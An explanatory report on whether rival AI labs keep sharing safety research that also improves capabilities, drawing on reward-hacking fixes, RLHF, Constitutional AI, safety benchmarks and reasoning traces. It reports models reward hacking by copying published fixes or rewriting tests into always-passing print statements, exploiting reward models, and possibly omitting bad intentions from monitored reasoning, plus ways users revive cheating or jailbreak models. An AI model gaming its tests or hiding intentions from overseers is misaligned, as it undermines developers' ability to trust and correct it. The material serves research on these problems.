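# Do rival AI labs keep sharing safety research once it also improves capabilities?

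## What rival labs could share, and why its value to competitors matters

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They also do safety research, studying how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Their safety findings include results, methods, tools and warnings. Labs publish some of these findings, share others with a few partners or a government, and keep the rest private.

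Labs have good reason to share safety findings, since an accident with one company's model can hurt the public and the rest of the industry. But some findings are also capability-relevant, meaning they help a competitor build a more useful, stronger or cheaper model. A lab that shares one of these gives up some of its advantage over competitors.

Cheating by coding models is a good example. Developers train these models on programming tasks and reward attempts that pass automatic tests. Many of the tasks are real bugs that somebody has already fixed, so a model can pass by copying the published fix. It can also pass by tampering with the tests. Researchers call both reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba (2026), found that attempts in which the team's model retrieved traces of the solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% for all attempts,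 so training tended to reward retrieving them.

To curb the cheating, the team used a monitor that compared the record of each attempt (commands, network connections, files opened) with a list of suspicious patterns and lowered the reward if it found a match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model checked recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the list. Across three coding benchmarks, the share of tasks the model passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

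The total pass rate, counting both honest and dishonest passes, fell from about 69% to about 61%. The monitor identified which passes involved cheating, so a trick it missed would count as an honest solution. The model could also probably have solved some of the extra tasks honestly all along. Still, the honest rate rose by half, and it is the better guide to what the product is worth because a customer's bug usually has no published fix to copy.

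The Qwen Team published its fix for reward hacking for anyone to read, and had itself drawn on published work, including a 2025 paper on monitoring by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Four months later, Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026) described its own defences in *MiMo-V2.6*. With these in place, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. But *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses reliable fixes for reward hacking as its example of safety work a lab might keep to itself, because safer models are often more useful.

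### What can pass between labs, and through which channel

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists many ways labs could work together, from swapping incident reports to pooling computing power and building joint models. The table ranks the five kinds of sharing that matter most here, from least to most useful to a competitor.

| What a lab shares | What the recipient gets | Use to a competitor |
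| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident warning | News that something went wrong, and roughly how | Little beyond knowing which hole to close |
| Evaluation result | A model's performance on a safety test | Some: it may show where a rival's product is weak |
| Evaluation tool | The test itself, with tasks and automatic graders | More: a grader can also supply rewards in training |
| Training method | A way to change how a model behaves | Much: it can go straight into the next model |
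| Access to a model or its internals | The chance to question the model or study its internal activity | Most: the recipient may copy abilities or learn about the design |

The order is only a rule of thumb, and evaluation tools don't fit it well, because a test that is hard to cheat on is also a good training environment. The Qwen Team built a judge that opens a generated web page in a browser, operates it as a user would, and scores the result. When the team used that judge to select training examples, an unfinished model's score on an in-house human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Xiaomi's training tasks show the same overlap. Before training, the company had a "hack agent" search the tasks for leaks, closed the ones it found, and repeated the process until the agent found none. It then released a set of training environments along with its training software.

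How a lab shares a finding matters as much as what kind of finding it is. Open exchange means publishing a finding for anyone to read and use, as in the Qwen and Xiaomi papers, while closed exchange means sharing it only with named partners or members of a group. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a closed exchange in which only member firms receive information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

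Disclosure to a government is different because the lab usually gets no finding in return. Incident reports, for example, typically go one way, from industry to an authority, within a set time after the event, according to slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute.

A lab can also share different parts of one finding through different channels. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They told the public that the newer post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses, but withheld their methods.

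### Three reasons to keep a finding back

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), distinguishes four risks of joint safety work between states: helping a particular rival, advancing the whole field, leaking sensitive information, and creating openings for deliberate harm. These distinctions also fit companies well. For a lab deciding what to publish, the risks come down to commercial loss, faster progress everywhere, and misuse.

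The most familiar risk of sharing is commercial loss. A competitor that gets the reward-hacking fix for free can sell a better coding model. Even a finding with no effect on coding skill may have commercial value, since a lab can profit from a reputation as the only safe one or from being first to comply with a new law. Makers of self-driving cars already seem to think this way. In 2025 interviews reported in the LessWrong essay, Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in that industry regarded safety knowledge as a private advantage. A lab can reduce the loss or make up for it, for instance by delaying sharing, charging a licence fee or asking for a finding in return.

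Fair terms don't help a lab that worries about the speed of the field, because if two labs swap safety findings that also improve capabilities, both move faster. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which researchers meant as a safety technique but which also improved model performance. A lab with this worry might publish only the part of a finding that carries the safety benefit, or might seek an agreement on pace, such as the promise on Felstead's list to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Bucknall and colleagues add that the concern can be a reason not to do the research at all, even alone.

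The risk of misuse depends on who reads a finding and what they do with it. Instructions for getting past a released model's safeguards are useful to criminals even if they don't help competitors. The natural remedy is managed access, in which only vetted people see the sensitive details, under agreed conditions. Delaying publication also helps if defenders use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, now plan to move their own systems to the newer cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

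A lab may give one of these reasons while acting on another, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell, though there are some clues. A lab that fears only misuse has little reason to withhold research from a competitor with equally good security. If its only fear is commercial loss, it should stop caring about secrecy once its rivals have made the same discovery themselves.

Much safety work probably goes unpublished because writing a good paper takes time, or because useful engineering may seem too minor to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives these as the likely causes in most cases and describes its darker explanations as partly speculation. Felstead argues that labs may also avoid working together because they fear antitrust action, even where the fear is unfounded, and notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what is allowed.

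### How rivals trade know-how

Companies were sharing useful knowledge with competitors long before AI. The classic study is of American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel (1988) reports interviews, mostly by telephone, with managers at 11 of the roughly 40 producers. He chose the four largest, six more at random, and Quanex, because others had named it as an exception.

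Staff at every firm except Quanex told von Hippel that they routinely traded process know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept track of the favours, but everyone expected them to be returned; Bayou Steel said the trade "must be reciprocal". Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the others and that its real competitors were makers of specialty steel, who normally kept their know-how secret. Von Hippel could not check what firms told him about their own trading, but their descriptions were detailed and similar.

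His explanation is a short piece of game theory. Suppose two firms each hold one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Let R be the profit a firm makes from a piece when the other firm has it too, and ΔR the extra profit from having it alone. Each firm then faces four possible outcomes:

- If both share, each earns 2R.
- If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR.
- A firm that receives without giving earns 2R + ΔR.
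- A firm that gives without receiving earns R.

In a single round, a firm always earns the most by taking know-how without giving any. But over many rounds, a firm that does this loses its partner, and both firms earn more by sharing than by keeping secrets whenever 2R > R + ΔR, which simplifies to R > ΔR. Von Hippel thought that most know-how meets this condition, because a competent engineer could work it out independently given time and money.

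Exclusive know-how can become much more valuable for a few months when a firm is short of time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again once somebody had won it. ΔR can also be large for years. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a particular shape, when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. It lost the advantage when its production people explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, and its sales department was furious. At the other extreme, von Hippel mentions chemical companies that told each other about the hazards of dioxin, as a case where sharing knowledge helps the firm that shares it.

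Fixes for reward hacking look more like ordinary know-how than like the secret of the rolled shape. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) described another fix in April 2026, two months before the Qwen paper. At Rutgers University, Wu and Tang let two small models, of three and four billion parameters, rewrite the tests that graded them. Both models learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed. Wu and Tang then found a pattern in the models' internal activity that went with taking shortcuts, and lowered the reward wherever that pattern was strong. Rutgers, Alibaba and Xiaomi published three different fixes within about six months. A lab that had kept its own version secret might not have stayed ahead for long, although a few months can matter a good deal just before a product launch.

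Von Hippel's model covers a single exchange between two firms. In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein modeled how far an idea travels as people pass it on. Two competitors take turns, and each can improve on an idea only after hearing it truthfully from the other. Honesty in the model depends on this assumption, because without it a firm could mislead its rival and keep receiving good ideas, undetected until the conversation was over.

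Whether the exchange continues depends on three quantities: the chance p that the listener comes up with an improvement, the value β of each new idea as a fraction of the one before, and the share θ of customers for whom the two firms compete. When the value of ideas falls at a steady rate, the firms keep talking if p × β is at least θ. Frontier labs sell to many of the same customers, so this condition is hard to meet. If two labs competed for 60% of their customers and β were 0.95, the listener would have to produce an improvement at least 63% of the time.

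Starting a conversation with a third firm is even harder, because the speaker hands over everything it learned in the previous conversation in the hope of getting the next idea back. The more it has learned, the less it wants to talk. In Stein's example, with β at 0.95, p at 0.5 and θ at 0.1, a firm passes on a bundle of up to six ideas but keeps seven or more to itself. Rough hunches therefore spread widely, while finished methods stay with a few firms. Stein deduced this from assumptions and did not test it on companies, but it fits the worry that labs will stop sharing the most valuable capability-relevant findings.

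### When sharing pays

Neither model has a separate term for the harm a rival's product might do. With that added, the condition is simple. A lab gains by sharing when

benefit of a safer rival + expected return > competitive loss.

The first term is the harm the lab itself avoids, such as a scandal that drives away customers or brings harsh regulation on everyone. The expected return is the value of what the lab gets back multiplied by the probability of getting it.

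The dollar figures in this example are invented. A lab has a fix that stops models from cheating and does nothing else. Having a safer rival is worth $4 million to the lab, and it estimates a 50% chance of getting back a finding worth $6 million, so the expected benefit of sharing is $7 million. The loss from sharing is only $2 million, so the lab shares. Then it discovers that the fix also makes models better at coding, which raises the loss from sharing to $20 million.

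| Case | Safer rival | Expected return | Competitive loss | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fix only stops cheating | 4 | 3 | 2 | +5 |
| It also improves coding | 4 | 3 | 20 | −13 |
| The same, shared six months later | 3 | 3 | 4 | +2 |
| The same, for an informal promise | 4 | 9 | 20 | −7 |
| The same, for an enforceable promise | 4 | 18 | 20 | +2 |

Delay works in this example because it reduces the potential loss from sharing more than it reduces the benefit. Most customers choose a supplier soon after a launch, so 16 of the 20 million is at stake in the first six months. The benefit of a safer rival is spread evenly over two years, so three quarters of it remains after six months. If the safety benefit also came mostly at the start, for example because the rival was about to release a dangerous model, waiting would remove the reason for sharing.

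In the last two rows, the rival offers a finding worth 18. The lab thinks an informal promise has a 50% chance of being kept, so it values the offer at 9 and declines. With a contract it can enforce, the lab values the offer at the full 18, which is just enough for it to accept. Von Hippel saw something similar in the oil and chemical industries, where experts told him that firms use formal licences because the know-how is worth so much.

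The condition predicts what a self-interested lab will do, which may not be what is best for everyone. Suppose the rival's users and the public would gain another 30 million from the safer model. The lab in the second row would still withhold the fix, since none of that gain would reach it. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes a tax break for labs that lose money by publishing, and here any break above 13 million would be enough to get the lab to publish.

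## Learning from human feedback, an alignment method that made better products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of what it does. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as an alignment method, a way to make a model act as its developers or users intend. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. The two labs shared the method before anyone knew how much it would improve capabilities, so its history is a good test of what labs keep sharing once they know.

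### How the method works

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't easily write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A reward formula based on the robot's sensors will probably leave something out, and the robot may then score well without scrambling the egg properly. They connect this problem to the wider worry about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

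For a language model, the training usually has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

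The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, its prediction is

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people chose. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they prefer B, in which case training changes the scores more. Only the difference between the scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

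A reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained hard against it can find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model produced by the first step:

adjusted reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability).

If training has made an answer 100 times as likely as before and β is 0.1 (an illustrative value), the penalty is 0.46. Subtracting it lowers an answer's score from 2 to 1.54. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

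### From a joint paper to InstructGPT

The 2017 paper had six authors. Three worked at DeepMind, two worked at OpenAI, and Tom Brown listed no employer. The experiments used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. They spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper gave the formulas and the practical tricks, such as assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

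The know-how also spread as people changed jobs. Jan Leike, a DeepMind co-author, had moved to OpenAI by 2022. Brown and Dario Amodei, an OpenAI co-author, were at Anthropic by then. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first project to apply the method to language models, later left for DeepMind. All three labs therefore employed people who had worked on RLHF from early on, and would have known a good deal about it even without the papers.

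The commercial value became clear with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained with the help of about 40 contractors. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs to learn from.

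The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest version with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Any competitor could read in the paper that RLHF had improved the model for customers more than making it a hundred times larger had, with less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

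One small team made these judgements, and its members agreed with each other about 73% of the time. But contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, and the results hardly changed on prompts customers had written for the original GPT-3.

Safety improved less evenly. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was no less biased. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. During training, they had told the contractors to put helpfulness first, even if a request might be harmful. A competitor that copied the method would have got a more obedient model, which would have been easier both to sell and to misuse.

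RLHF also lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning the performance a model loses when it is aligned. They reduced it by mixing text from GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. With this change InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, but remained behind on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

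They worried that companies might not adopt a method with a high alignment tax. Adoption also matters for sharing, because a safety method does the public little good if the recipient doesn't use it. But a low tax also makes the method more valuable to competitors.

### Replacing human labels with AI feedback

Anthropic published a way to do much of this training with less human work. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced people's judgements about harm with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution.

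Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote it, often several times. Training on the final versions produced a less harmful model. That model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human rankings of harmlessness in training the reward model, but the researchers still used human rankings for helpfulness.

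Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than earlier Anthropic models of similar helpfulness trained on human feedback. It was also less evasive. The earlier models had learned to dodge awkward questions because crowdworkers rewarded them for it. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because this time Anthropic instructed crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

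Constitutional AI matters for capabilities mainly because it saves money and time. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and a developer who changes the goal may have to collect them again. With AI feedback, the developer can edit the principles and run the training again. Anthropic put the principles, the prompts and sample answers online, so competitors could start from a working example.

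### Did this research speed up commercial AI?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people in AI safety concluded that RLHF had done more harm than good by making AI profitable and drawing in more money. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses RLHF as its example of work that is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities.

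In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the RLHF work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until the simple methods work. Some more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same parts as RLHF. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable models already were and made progress come later and more abruptly.

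Christiano argued that other companies would have developed RLHF as soon as it mattered to their profits, and that imitating good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild guess" was that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He did not think RLHF research was good by default, and wanted researchers to show that a project addressed a real alignment failure.

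Christiano's main critic in the comments thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic also thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. No other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was free, easy to use and trained for conversation, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

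By the end of the exchange, Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Neither had a way to measure this. They also disagreed about how much RLHF adds to imitation. The InstructGPT paper provides some evidence on this, since its contractors preferred the full model to the version trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. That is a big difference for a product, though training the imitation-only version on more good examples might have narrowed it.

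The critic was probably right that RLHF was worth a lot commercially, but Christiano argues more convincingly that secrecy would not have lasted. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human comparisons and said that their method followed the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to show that it worked with modern neural networks and a practical amount of human time. A competent team could have found that out for itself, which was von Hippel's reason for thinking that most know-how is worth trading. Still, a delay of a year or two might have mattered to people who wanted more time to prepare for powerful AI.

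### How closely safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability, which people still commonly argued about from intuition two years after ChatGPT's release. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

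| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer, as judged by a model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer, as judged by users | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
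| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as safety progress, which the researchers called safetywashing.

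MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena test roughly what RLHF trains for, so their high correlations support the view that pleasing users and building a stronger product are hard to separate. Labs seem to give up much less of an advantage by sharing defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. But a correlation across different models can't show what one method does to one model. On TruthfulQA, for example, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. InstructGPT was built on GPT-3, so a more capable starting model can't explain the gain.

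Later studies support part of this picture and complicate the rest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test and often the only one companies report for a new model, followed reasoning ability more closely than it followed other measures of bias. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same aspect of safety often ranked models quite differently, so the "around half" in *Safetywashing* depends a good deal on the choice of benchmarks.

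Among agents, which carry out tasks with tools, more capable models were sometimes less safe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also reports early signs from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

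Such small samples can mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 it disappeared (+0.02). Scoring rules can mislead too, since on one benchmark a program that called everything unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models. A lab that wants to know whether a safety finding would help its competitors will learn more by testing its own model with and without the method.

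### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, a more recent method, has been through that kind of test. It is used with training examples that teach a model something useful along with something bad, such as programming solutions that cheat. In each training prompt, developers ask for the bad behaviour, for example by telling the model to write code that works only on the test it can see. They leave this instruction out when people use the model. The idea is that the model learns to cheat only when asked.

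In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, trained a small model on programming solutions that all cheated. With two of the four prompt instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after the training than before. It had apparently learned from the examples to write proper code and follow instructions without making cheating its default. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so changing the prompt alone does not explain the result.

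In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheated on 96% of new problems after ordinary training on cheating solutions. After training with a form of inoculation that also mixed in clean examples, it cheated on 5% and wrote correct code for 65%.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic later used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview. A competitor could use it to get value from flawed training tasks, since adding a sentence to a prompt takes much less work than rewriting thousands of tests. Wichers and colleagues nevertheless published their code as well as the idea.

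Keeping the technique secret might not have gained Anthropic much, because a separate group, Tan and colleagues, also described it, and anyone who hears the idea can try it in an afternoon. Publishing also let outsiders test the technique for free. *Countdown-Code* (2026) confirmed on two other Qwen models that cheating almost vanished once the added instruction was removed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reported less encouraging results from reinforcement learning, where models trained with inoculation still cheated in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the prompt. Under one of those prompts, a model with no protection cheated in about 50% of cases. The results varied a lot between runs.

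Outsiders also found that a user can bring the cheating back by typing the inoculation instruction, since it is ordinary English. When Africa and Holmes used such instructions on their inoculated Qwen model, it cheated 76% of the time. They replaced the English instruction with a new token, an invented word that users cannot enter, and the rate fell to 30%, about the same as before any of this training. Their version did not work for flattery or harassment. Anthropic can use this work for its own models without an agreement with anyone, a kind of benefit that von Hippel's two-firm model leaves out.

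### What stayed public and what became private

The ideas behind all three methods stayed public, in enough detail for others to use them. Labs still publish methods like these. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi had its model reflect on the faulty reasoning in early cases of cheating, revise that step and continue properly. The team then added the corrected examples to a middle stage of training.

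Labs have been less willing to share the data and models they used with these methods. OpenAI published InstructGPT's formulas, prompt counts and sample answers, but withheld the customers' prompts, the contractors' rankings and the reward model. Bai and colleagues noted in 2022 that the human labels behind RLHF "often remain private". Labs also began to publish less about their current training, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out how the company had trained the model.

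Competition is one possible reason for holding back the data. Privacy is another, because customers' prompts can contain personal information, which OpenAI tried to filter out even for its own use. But the data was also very useful for training. Ouyang and colleagues compared their imitation-only model, trained on about 13,000 prompts, with two versions of GPT-3 trained on around a million examples from public collections. The contractors preferred the public-data versions only 27% and 30% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to grade, such as classifying texts, while more than half of what customers wanted was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

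A competitor could hire its own 40 contractors fairly cheaply, but it could not easily get requests like those of OpenAI's customers without customers of its own. Constitutional AI made human labels less important for teaching a model to avoid harm, but Anthropic still relied on human comparisons to teach helpfulness, which customers pay for.

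## Written reasoning, useful for oversight and for copying a model

At the time of InstructGPT and Constitutional AI, the data that labs guarded came mostly from people, in the form of customers' prompts and contractors' rankings. Newer models generate valuable data themselves. Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model works through it in text, often at length. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought.

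An overseer can check a model's written reasoning for signs of plans to cheat or do harm. A competitor can train its own model on the same text, giving that model some of the original's abilities. A lab that lets outsiders check its model's reasoning therefore also gives competitors text to train on.

### Rewarding correct steps

Labs had a safety reason to care about written reasoning before they had a product built on it. A model rewarded only for correct final answers (outcome supervision) can earn the reward with bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Process supervision instead rewards each correct step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on grade-school maths in 2022 and found that they produced similar numbers of correct answers.

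*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, more human feedback and harder problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to competition problems from the public MATH dataset. Contractors marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first mistake.

One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. Suppose a solution correctly reaches 5x = 6x − 14 but then concludes that x = 7 instead of 14. A label on the outcome shows only that the solution failed. Labels on each step also show that the only error is in the last line.

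The team used the labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Four steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.81, but three at 0.99 and one at 0.30 give 0.29, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

For each test problem, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. Its pick was correct on 78.2% of 500 problems. A reward model trained on outcomes did worse, even though it had about ten times as much training data. On questions from recent exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the pick was correct 72.9% of the time with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of supervision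 differed. Process supervision gave better results in that experiment too, at every amount of training data tested.

Lightman and colleagues argued that the method helps alignment because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed and leaves a model less room to exploit the reward, and that it helps performance because it shows where a solution went wrong. Aligning InstructGPT had made it worse at some tasks, a loss known as an alignment tax. Here the tax was negative, meaning that the safer method also performed better, and the team hoped this would encourage labs to adopt it. They cautioned that the result might not hold outside maths.

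The method was clearly relevant to capabilities, yet OpenAI released more than it had with InstructGPT: all 1,085,590 step labels, the instructions for contractors and the list of 500 test problems. The problems were already public, so the data contained no customer's private text. It probably also mattered that nobody was selling a reasoning model in May 2023.

The step labels would have been expensive for a competitor to collect, but cheaper substitutes soon appeared. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several. One of them, Math-Shepherd (2023), scored a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reached the right answer. *LeanPRM* itself takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

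### Why OpenAI hid o1's traces

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Hunter Lightman was on the research team, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. But OpenAI described the training only as large-scale reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether it included process supervision.

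OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see a summary written by the model instead of the raw trace. The company cited user experience, competitive advantage and keeping open the option of monitoring the traces.

A reasoning trace helps an overseer only if the model writes it freely. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning polite and within company policy, the model might still have bad intentions but stop writing them down. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things the company doesn't want users to read. OpenAI therefore chose not to train the reasoning this way and hid it from users.

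This is a good reason to keep raw traces out of a consumer product, but a weaker reason to withhold them from safety researchers who agree not to republish them. Competitive advantage better explains withholding them from researchers, since any copy that leaves the company might reach a competitor. OpenAI acknowledged that its decision had disadvantages. One of them immediately annoyed developers, who had to pay for reasoning text they couldn't see, as Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

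### DeepSeek publishes R1

Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable scores. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power could run R1 and read its full traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also explained how DeepSeek trained the model.

They began with a version called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had set its reasoning apart from the answer. Training then compared each attempt with the other 15:

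advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to label steps or write model solutions. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, and its traces grew much longer.

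After further training, the finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. It also solved 97.3% of the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside, which had become a standard test. DeepSeek got less use out of process supervision itself, for which OpenAI had released an expensive dataset, and turned out not to need it. Guo and colleagues tried the method and gave it up because they found it hard to define a step outside maths and to judge whether one was correct. Their model also learned to exploit the reward model. They did find that such reward models were good at choosing the best of several answers, which is how OpenAI had tested its own.

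DeepSeek said R1 may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by them. It said it had not included these answers deliberately. As a check, the team applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. The method therefore works without any of o1's reasoning. The experiment can't rule out that OpenAI's outputs helped R1, but in either case hiding o1's reasoning kept OpenAI ahead for only a few months.

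R1 also supports OpenAI's worry about what happens to traces that users can read. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless, it scored the whole response, including the trace. This makes the reasoning more pleasant to read, but it also rewards the model for leaving out anything that looks bad.

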